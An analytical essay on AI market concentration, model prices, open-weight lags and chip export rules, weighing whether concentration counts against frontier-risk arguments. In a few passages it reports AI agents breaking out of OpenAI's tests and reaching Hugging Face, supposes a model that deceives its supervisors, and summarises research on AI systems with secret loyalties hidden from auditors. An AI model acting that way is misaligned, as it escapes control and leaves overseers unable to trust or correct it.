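*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed data on the model market. It studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can buy access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Between January and December 2025, the number of models available rose from 253 to 651, and the number of developers offering them rose from 43 to 85. Most of the new developers specialised in open-weight models. The number of developers selling closed models, which include most frontier models, stayed about the same.

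The most-used model also usually kept its lead for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest market share at some point in the year. The ten leading models at the end of 2025 had held 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier.

Turnover does not always reduce concentration. If three companies with 50, 30 and 10 percent of a market keep swapping places, its HHI stays above 3,500. But turnover shows that customers can leave a leader that falls behind, which the HHI doesn't measure.

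Data from OpenRouter probably overstate how readily businesses switch models, since the service is designed to make switching easy. Demirer and colleagues also found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. Most firms that used several sent over 90 percent of their work to one.

The number of developers near the frontier depends on the task. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on tests of professional work such as tax and corporate finance. Dozens of suppliers also offer cheap translation. But customers who buy AI for programming mostly use models close to the frontier, and those who need the best programming agent may have only two or three suppliers. In November 2026 the two leading models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, were Anthropic's Claude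 Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI had already seen signs in May that these two companies were consolidating the market, because their revenue let them secure more computing power than others.

### Falling prices

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from under 40 percent to over 90 percent a year, largely because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing a task fell by a factor of 13 a year.

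These figures apply to a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that, across all models on sale, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent range of 10 to 59 percent. *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by price and finds that token prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest group and every 1.55 years in the middle group. Prices in the most expensive group did not fall steadily.

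| What the estimate measures | Period | Fall per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of completing a task | Since 2023 | About 92% | Epoch AI |
| Lowest cost of a fixed benchmark score | April 2024–November 2025 | 80–90% | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Price per token, cheapest group | 2020–2026 | About 47% | Du |
| Price per token, all models, adjusted for capability | January 2025–July 2026 | About 40% | Zhu |
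| Price per token, middle group | 2020–2026 | About 36% | Du |

Nearly all of the price drop that Zhu measured came from new models. The list prices of existing models fell by only about 7 percent a year, so customers had to change models to get most of the savings. Zhu found no drop in the first seven months of 2026, but the index uses list prices, which exclude any discounts that large customers negotiated.

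Epoch AI has treated falling prices as a sign of both greater efficiency and a more competitive market. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two, using the difference between price trends for closed and open-weight models to estimate the effect of competition. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They estimated that competition had a smaller effect than better algorithms, which cut costs by a factor of about three each year. A monopolist whose costs fell that much would probably lower its prices too, so falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they first appear.

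The same researchers found that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. The price of a given level of capability falls quickly, but a customer who always wants the newest model may pay more each year.

The OpenRouter data are also relevant to AI Now's use of the Jevons paradox. For efficiency gains to increase total compute use, a 10 percent price cut has to raise use by more than about 10 percent. Demirer and colleagues found a response just above that level for a given model from a given provider. Some of the extra use came from customers who switched from another provider, so the response of the whole market is probably smaller. The estimate covers only the short run and excludes new uses that people might invent later, but it suggests that more efficient models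 could reduce the cloud companies' business at first.

### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag of an open-weight model like this:

lag = release date of the open model − earliest date when a closed model scored at least as high

yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a combined index of benchmarks, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A lag of a few months can therefore still leave a large difference in capability.

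Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lagged the frontier by an average of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, the later gap was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In autumn 2026, tests of specific skills showed longer lags of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

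*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because public questions can end up in a model's training data.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. American companies release some too. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) lists Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that the start-up Thinking Machines released in July.

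The best of these models can now do valuable work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid growth. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

However, low prices have not drawn most customers to open models. On OpenRouter in 2025, open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30 percent and declined after August. Many customers must care about qualities that benchmarks miss. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, concluded that such differences could help developers keep their pricing power.

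An open model that catches up within ten months still limits how long a developer can charge extra for a new capability. But ten months can be worth a great deal in this market, where Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in one quarter.

### New suppliers of computing power

The number of companies running models for customers on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. They compete on price, speed and reliability. Customers can switch between these hosts and keep the same model.

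The largest developers can also use chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. In April 2026 Anthropic signed further deals with Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI reported that Amazon aimed to have a gigawatt of Trainium chips running for Anthropic that year. These deals make Anthropic less dependent on Nvidia, but they direct more spending to two hyperscalers.

Developers can also build data centres. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 its two Colossus sites in Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of what OpenAI was using. A new company can build on this scale in under three years, though few founders can raise as much money as Musk. xAI filled the sites with Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave, the best-known new cloud company, has relied heavily on Nvidia and Microsoft. New companies have entered the market at this level, and most have become Nvidia customers.

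### The economists' case

Economists have long argued that a market with few sellers can still be competitive. In Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, two companies sell identical products and each can serve every customer. Either can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls until it equals the cost of production. A century later, William Baumol and colleagues argued that even a single seller may have to keep its prices low if a rival could enter quickly and leave without losing its investment.

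Market shares are also a poor guide to the future when a market is growing fast. Suppose a company has 80 percent of a market that triples every year, but wins only 30 percent of the new business. Its share falls to 47 percent after one year and 36 percent after two, even if it never loses a customer. A regulator that opened a case because of the 80 percent share might finish it after the company had stopped dominating the market.

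The findings of Demirer and colleagues fit this argument well. Leaders lost their positions within months, newcomers kept arriving, and customers got better models for the same money. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and a third is at both Amazon and Boston University. Microsoft and Amazon have an interest in the conclusion that AI is competitive, but Demirer and colleagues do not argue against regulation. They also acknowledge that data, computing power and expertise limit competition among closed models and give their developers significant influence.

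AI doesn't meet some of the conditions in the economists' models. Bertrand's result depends on identical products and plentiful capacity, but AI models differ and chips have been scarce. A developer that leaves the market can sell its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on training. The top three cloud companies have kept a steady combined share as the market has grown, so growth doesn't have to erode the leaders' position. The economists are right that a high share proves little by itself, so each market has to be judged on its own evidence.

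### What a user of Kimi K3 has to buy

In "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters" (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and build on. But they argue that openness alone does not break up concentrated power, because the people who use these models still need chips, cloud services and ways to reach customers, and large companies control much of all three.

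Kimi K3 is a good test of this argument. Moonshot released the model's 2.8 trillion parameters for anyone to download on 16 July 2026. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's B300 chip has about 288 gigabytes, so a copy needs at least ten chips, which means two standard eight-chip servers. Each chip rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index published with The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Renting all 16 would cost about $115 an hour, or $1 million a year. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the cost, possibly with some loss of quality.

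Adapting the model can cost little more than running it if the user trains only a small set of additional parameters. Adjusting every parameter takes more memory, about 16 bytes per parameter with a common method, because the computer also has to store the pending changes and a record of earlier ones. That comes to about 45 terabytes, or 20 servers, which together would rent for roughly $28,000 a day.

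To retrain the model from scratch, someone with only its parameters would have to assemble new data and work out much of the training method. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires a developer to release code and information about the training data as well as the parameters (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). As a rough illustration, if Kimi K3 had the same proportions as DeepSeek-V3 and used as much training text, its final run would take about 11.6 million chip-hours and cost $23 million at $2 an hour. The true figure could easily be half or double that, and experiments would cost extra.

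| Task | What the user needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a hosted copy | Payment for each token | Moonshot or another hosting company |
| Run a private copy | 8 to 16 B300 chips | A cloud company, or Nvidia through a server maker |
| Adjust every parameter | About 160 B300 chips, training data and engineers | The same companies, plus the user's own data and staff |
| Retrain from scratch | Thousands of chips for weeks or months, a huge set of data and a research team | Cloud and chip companies, plus data that the user must collect or license |

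A user could choose AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's, but TSMC manufactures both. The *Nature* article is therefore right that people who use open models still depend on the chip industry. A company selling a product based on Kimi K3 also has to find customers, perhaps through a cloud marketplace or an app store.

The article's title is overstated, however. The owner of a closed model can raise its price, change it or withdraw it, while someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it and change hosts at any time. This makes a large practical difference to a hospital or bank that can afford $1 million a year, but much less to a group that hopes to build a rival to Kimi K3.

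### The November 2026 chip rule and Moonshot

Moonshot's difficulties show how much a capable developer still depends on access to chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, wrote that it should stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical exports.

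According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China, or owned by Chinese parents, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to groups of linked data centres and to customers from several other countries. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, this gives:

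1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A cluster of 760 H100s could run many copies of Kimi K3, but it is a little over a third the size of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. The rule therefore restricts frontier training much more than everyday use. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had approached the performance of leading American systems with comparatively little compute. Yu also reported allegations that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia hardware and improperly extracted capabilities from American models. Days later, Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, described Moonshot's plans for a significantly larger successor and its search for more Blackwell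 chips.

Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week the US announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was worth about 1.5 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but it mattered to Moonshot's plans.

People familiar with the company told reporters that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. This is a worst-case forecast from unnamed sources, made a week after the rule took effect. But a delay that long would let the gap with closed models grow much larger between releases. If each new Kimi model were four months behind the closed frontier at release, it would be ten months behind when its successor arrived six months later,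 or 16 months behind if the successor took a year.

The Business Times reported that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The chip rule could delay the release further, into 2027. If open models stay close to the frontier partly by copying closed ones, the companies at the frontier have some control over how fast their cheapest competitors improve. However, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for such designs.

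Moonshot's case supports the dependence claim, since even a very efficient developer expected to slow down without American chips. It is poor evidence for the power claim, because the US government imposed the limit and Nvidia would presumably have been willing to sell. A European start-up with enough money can still rent the chips Moonshot lost, and may even pay less for them. The rental price of a B300 fell by 7 percent in the weeks to late November, as some Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

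The rule may still favour large American companies. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many sales to companies based in the US. Amazon could therefore find it easier than a Malaysian competitor to build a data centre in Malaysia. This is the kind of policy AI Now means when it warns that governments entrench incumbents, although it is too early to measure the effect.

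### Competition at each layer

Competition among AI developers can increase the profits of chip suppliers such as Nvidia. Every new developer needs chips, so when chips are scarce, more developers means more bidders. This helps explain why GPU rental prices rose in early 2026 even though many older AI capabilities had become cheap.

Cloud companies are in between. A business that wants to run an open model can choose from dozens of hosts, but a developer that wants tens of thousands of chips in one place can still choose from only a handful of companies. Nvidia has some competitors in chip design, but TSMC has very few in manufacturing and ASML has none.

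The evidence is thinnest for applications. Demirer and colleagues studied models that businesses buy through programming interfaces, so their results don't cover consumer chatbots or the AI features in search engines and office software. AI Now expects Google and Microsoft to benefit most from their existing customers in those products. High turnover of models on OpenRouter doesn't show whether office workers would switch away from the assistant that came with Word.

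## Does concentration count against frontier-risk arguments?

Market shares and supply contracts are evidence that AI developers depend on a few companies. The AI Now Institute also uses this evidence to argue that policymakers worry too much about catastrophes from future systems. That conclusion needs further premises, which AI Now's publications rarely state separately.

### How AI Now uses the data

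Vipra and Myers West spend nearly all of their report on chips, clouds and costs, but they write in the introduction that some people who want to control compute favour export controls "to mitigate existential risk while ignoring near-term harms". The footnote cites a 2022 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The paper's title is about enforcing export controls for national security, so it looks like weak evidence that people worried about human extinction ignore near-term harms.

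Brennan and colleagues are harsher in *Artificial Power*. They write that the people most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. They argue that warnings have a "Streisand effect", in which drawing attention to dangerous AI encourages more people to use it. The obvious check would be to compare adoption before and after a prominent warning, but the passage gives no such figures. Brennan and colleagues also think talk of existential risk has reduced the policy debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down.

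The chapter discusses market power in its history of scaling. It argues that larger models favoured the few companies that already controlled compute and data, "in whose hands power would be further concentrated if AGI ever were achieved". Many people who worry about frontier risk would agree.

In the report's executive summary, Amba Kak and her two co-authors criticize a misplaced focus on "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds" and ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. Meredith Whittaker had made a similar point more bluntly in a May 2023 interview with the magazine Fast Company, arguing that the biggest risk of AI was the corporations that control it.

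These statements contain four arguments:

- Corporate power is a more certain harm than a future catastrophe, so it should come first.
- Rules written for frontier risk, such as licences and compute thresholds, favour companies that already own compute.
- Claims about AI's vast future power make those companies more valuable.
- The danger comes from the companies and not from the systems.

A person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

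### Whether the more certain harm should come first

The evidence of corporate power is good, at least for chips and for ordinary cloud services in Britain. But customers' dependence on a supplier only gives it the opportunity to do harm, and regulators have measured little of that harm. Many of the abuses that AI Now documents, such as those in immigration enforcement or in prices based on a customer's personal data, come from the organisations that use AI and could happen even in a market with many AI suppliers. To blame them on concentration, AI Now would have to show that they are worse where there are fewer suppliers.

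A certain harm also doesn't automatically deserve priority over an uncertain one. Suppose a government has time for only one new policy. It can reduce a certain harm of size 100 by 5 percent, or it can cut the chance of a catastrophe of size 10,000 from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. The first policy reduces expected harm by 5 and the second by 20.

certain harm: 100 × 0.05 = 5

catastrophe: 10,000 × (0.02 − 0.018) = 20

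The government should work on preventing the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1 percent and the policy again cut it by a tenth, the benefit would be only 1, and the certain harm should come first. The answer depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how much policy can do about it, and Nvidia's market share doesn't help estimate any of these. It is reasonable to distrust these calculations when the probability is a guess, but anyone who puts corporate power first because its harms are certain is also guessing that the probability of catastrophe is low.

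AI Now did offer the right kind of evidence, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey is now dated. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The survey question was also about AGI, and a system can do great damage to computer networks without being generally intelligent. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a hostile account of Anthropic's warnings, mentions the AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests and hit Hugging Face. That incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it makes loss of control harder to describe as purely hypothetical.

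The argument also assumes that attention to one problem takes attention away from the other. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The participants were members of the public, and a legislature with limited time may behave differently.

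In Britain, the CMA handles competition and a separate institute tests frontier models, so a different body can work on each problem. In the US, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation had largely stalled, so catastrophic risk can hardly have used up Congress's time. AI Now would have better evidence if agency budgets or committee schedules showed that work on frontier risk had displaced work on competition.

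### Whether frontier-risk rules favour large companies

Market data are more useful here because the argument is about costs. Complying with a safety rule is often a fixed cost, like training a model. If a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, that is about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, but 20 percent of revenue for a start-up with $100 million in annual sales. Licensing also adds delay, and companies that already hold a licence have a reason to lobby against newcomers.

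Compute thresholds exist partly to solve this problem. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the cost per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, such a run would cost:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.3 × 10²⁴) × $5.576 million ≈ $170 million

Few start-ups spend that much on a final training run. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. V3, the best-known cheap challenger, needed about a third of that, so it would have fallen below both thresholds.

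A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as chips improve. By 2030, some of the models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will probably come from fairly small companies. Lawmakers can raise the threshold or add a test of company size. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Whether a frontier-risk rule entrenches incumbents therefore depends heavily on how legislators write it. Researchers could test for entrenchment by comparing how many developers enter the market, and how much funding they raise, just above and just below a threshold.

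The objection also applies to AI Now's own programme. Brennan and colleagues want "bright-line rules" and regulation of every stage of AI's life cycle, which would also bring fixed costs. They would presumably not accept those costs as a reason to drop their proposals.

### What chip and cloud companies have said about such rules

If frontier-risk rules reliably protected the companies that own or sell compute, we would expect those companies to ask for them. Some have, but Nvidia has mostly opposed such rules.

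| Proposal | In favour | Against, or wanted major changes |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models (2023) | OpenAI, Microsoft | IBM |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| US "diffusion rule" limiting chip exports to most countries (January 2025) | Anthropic | Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft |
| GAIN AI Act, giving American buyers first call on chips (2025) | Microsoft and, reportedly, Amazon | Nvidia |

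The last two proposals were mainly about national security, but they would have controlled AI through its hardware, as many frontier-risk proposals do. Nvidia also campaigned in 2025 against building kill switches into chips. It has a clear financial interest in opposing hardware controls, since it took a $4.5 billion charge when the US stopped sales of its H20 chip to China that spring.

In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and suggested that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied this. Huang and AI Now both accuse those who warn about AI of serving their own interests, which is awkward for AI Now because Nvidia is at the centre of its market data.

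Microsoft's position in 2023 fits AI Now's suspicion best. The company proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them, when it already owned many data centres. OpenAI's record fits the suspicion less well. It asked Congress for licences in 2023, but a year later it opposed SB 1047, a bill that might have bound it. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm a16z were among the main funders of a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation.

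A company's opposition to a rule doesn't prove that the rule would hurt it, since the company may prefer no rule at all to one that slightly favours it. But this record is hard to reconcile with the idea that chip and cloud companies use frontier-risk arguments as a strategy. They have backed or fought each proposal largely according to how it would affect their sales.

### The November 2026 proposals

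On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits on frontier development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five elements of a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

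Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise in steps, with safeguards in place before each one.

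The law as written would place most of the direct burden on the leading developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is two months ahead and waits 90 days on its own could lose its lead. If the law also covers its closest rival, each company waits after finishing its own model and the two-month gap remains. Developers outside the law would benefit most. Open models were about four months behind in May 2026, which is as long as two 60-day waits.

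They would probably gain less than that, because people can keep doing research during the wait, and some followers improve by learning from the leaders' models. Waits this short may not improve safety much either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

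A ceiling like OpenAI's could help or hurt the leading companies. If nobody may pass it for a year, followers have a year to catch up. But if a company may pass it by demonstrating good safeguards, the companies with the largest safety teams will probably pass first, and a newcomer could be stuck below it. This second version should worry AI Now. In September, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported critics' fears that a slowdown could consolidate the leading developers' power just as many others were trying to catch up.

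How much a limit constrains each company also depends on what it measures. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer could keep a model's perplexity at the limit and still improve the model through later stages of training, so the limit would constrain companies that are good at those stages less.

The cloud companies would lose little from a short delay, because Anthropic owes them minimum payments however slowly it trains. Anthropic could use the spare chips to serve customers. A long slowdown would reduce new orders for cloud capacity and chips, which would hurt Nvidia and TSMC. It is hard to see how a rule that caused such a slowdown would benefit the companies that control compute.

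Two details of Anthropic's plan also count against reading it as a way to protect the company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. Large companies usually want the opposite on both points. However, the areas where states could not go further might still give the company protection.

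The best case on the other side is Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published in September in response to an earlier essay with similar ideas. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. For example, if Anthropic already pays $50 million a year for evaluators, a law requiring them adds $50 million a year to each competitor's costs and nothing to Anthropic's.

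Karpf also doubted that evaluators could stay independent while working in the offices of a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argued that either Anthropic's backers would pay them similar salaries or they would eventually apply to work there. These are good objections to the design, but Karpf does not object to slowing down as such. He wants the government to do the enforcing, and the November outline partly meets that demand by asking for legislation.

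Competition authorities should notice a legal problem with OpenAI's plan for rivals to agree to limit AI capabilities. US antitrust law is generally hostile to agreements between competitors to hold back what they produce, so this one could be unlawful without a statute or official approval. Officials would also want to make sure that the companies weren't competing less on price. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is in tension with asking rivals to agree on how good their products may become.

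### Who gains from warnings

AI Now's examples of profitable talk about the future are mostly promises. Brennan and colleagues cite an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. They also cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres by arguing that AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. Promises like these plainly help to raise money, and so does boasting about a $30 trillion potential market, as Karpf says Anthropic did before going public.

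The effect of a warning is harder to predict. It implies that the product is powerful, but it also invites regulation and lawsuits, and may put off customers such as hospitals or banks. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department, but doesn't show that it brought in customers. AI Now's argument also has the odd consequence that if warnings about AI have led to tighter export controls, as Brennan and colleagues believe, those warnings have cost Nvidia, the most important incumbent, many sales.

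There is one suggestive piece of market data. Parekh, citing Reuters, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading after the November announcement. Investors may have expected weaker competition, or they may have been relieved that the delay was so short. Part of the rise may have had nothing to do with the essay. A proper test would look at many announcements and calculate, for each:

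abnormal return = company's return − return expected from the market that day

If warnings raise the value of the companies that issue them, abnormal returns on the days of those warnings should be positive on average. Comparing them with the returns on days of optimistic announcements would show which kind of statement raises company value more.

AI Now's argument is also weaker now that investors can value AI companies on actual earnings as well as stories about the future. In June 2025, Brennan and colleagues wrote that "No profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon". By September 2026, Karpf was reporting two consecutive profitable quarters at Anthropic.

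Even if warnings are profitable, they may be true. A seller of smoke alarms profits from the belief that houses catch fire. The seller's interest is a reason to give its word less weight, and Bayes' rule shows how much less:

P(danger | warning) = P(danger) × P(warning | danger) ÷ P(warning)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of serious danger, and a company that profits from warnings would issue one 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. The company's warning should raise that person's estimate only to 22 percent. Now suppose an outsider with nothing to gain would warn 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. The outsider's warning should raise the same 20 percent estimate to 60 percent. The company's warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it gives no reason to think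 the danger is less likely than before.

The views of people who own no compute deserve more attention than Amodei's. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, has warned about catastrophic risk for years while working at a university. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China, which would badly hurt Anthropic's share price. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

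Some outsiders are less independent than they look. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded a good deal of research on existential risk, also led Anthropic's first large investment round. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. Its 1,171 signatories all worked for frontier AI companies, so many of them presumably own shares in those companies.

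Employees can still provide evidence of sincerity. Trent reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" they could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the risk above 10 percent within ten years. Karpf also thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, though not strong enough to delay going public. Sincere people can be wrong, and finding out whether these people are requires examining their arguments and testing the models.

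### Whether the danger lies in the companies or the systems

Concentrated power and model misbehavior can each cause harm without the other. A monopolist could use a perfectly obedient model to spy on its customers, and a careful public laboratory with no shareholders could train a model that deceives its supervisors. Whittaker's claim is persuasive about the first case but doesn't help with the second.

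Most real cases involve both. When agents escaped from OpenAI's tests, the company's containment had failed, but the agents also had to be able and inclined to break out. Amodei accepts much of the point about companies, writing that whether people lose control of a model "depends on how carefully it is trained" and on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong.

Market shares help show how many companies' mistakes could matter and how far one failure could spread. Brennan and colleagues give the example of banks, hospitals and schools that rely on the same cloud provider and could all go down at once. But companies are not the only source of risk. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so a criminal can use it without a large company's permission. Wider access weakens the companies' hold on the technology but may increase the risk of criminal misuse.

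To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare models of similar ability from companies, universities and governments. AI Now would have a much stronger case if dangerous behaviour followed commercial pressure. If it rose with capability regardless of the developer, the systems themselves would need separate attention.

The two camps already agree that AI companies release systems too early. Vipra and Myers West write that concentration gives cloud companies an incentive to keep their position by "racing to release products before they're ready for widespread use". Amodei (2026) blames a commercial "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

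AI Now and Amodei disagree about what causes the haste, which matters for policy. A monopolist with no serious challengers has little reason to hurry, but three or four huge companies fighting over the same market have strong reasons to, so the concentration AI Now describes and the competition Amodei describes can both be features of the same race. Breaking up those companies, however, might add competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. It finds that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. If that is right, antitrust enforcement in AI would work best alongside safety rules that bind every competitor, whereas if AI Now is right that dominance drives the haste, breaking up the companies would slow development by itself.

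### Frontier-risk research based on the same data

Some researchers treat concentration as an opportunity. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that compute is the easiest input to AI for governments to control. Large data centres are hard to hide, governments can withhold chips but not ideas, and officials can count chips and operations. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated, so a regulator needs the cooperation of only a few companies. Governments could therefore see who is training large models, direct compute towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules against dangerous ones.

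Vipra and Myers West noticed this interest in 2023 and mentioned a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to sell chips only to companies that could show they would use them safely and ethically. The same facts about Nvidia, TSMC and ASML thus support opposite policies. An antitrust regulator would want more chip makers, while an official who has to track every large chip shipment would want fewer.

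Sastry and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, warned that badly designed compute controls could invade privacy and centralise power, and recommended leaving small amounts of compute unregulated. The US chip rule of November 2026 is an example of regulating AI through compute, and it may favour American cloud companies over foreign ones. This somewhat supports AI Now's fear about such rules, although this one was meant to restrict China.

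*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar and published by the research group Forethought, comes much closer to AI Now's own concern. It treats concentrated power as one of the catastrophes to prevent. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a company's leaders or a head of state might be able to seize power with almost no one's help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry especially about AI systems that are loyal to one person, systems with secret loyalties that auditors can't detect, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful models.

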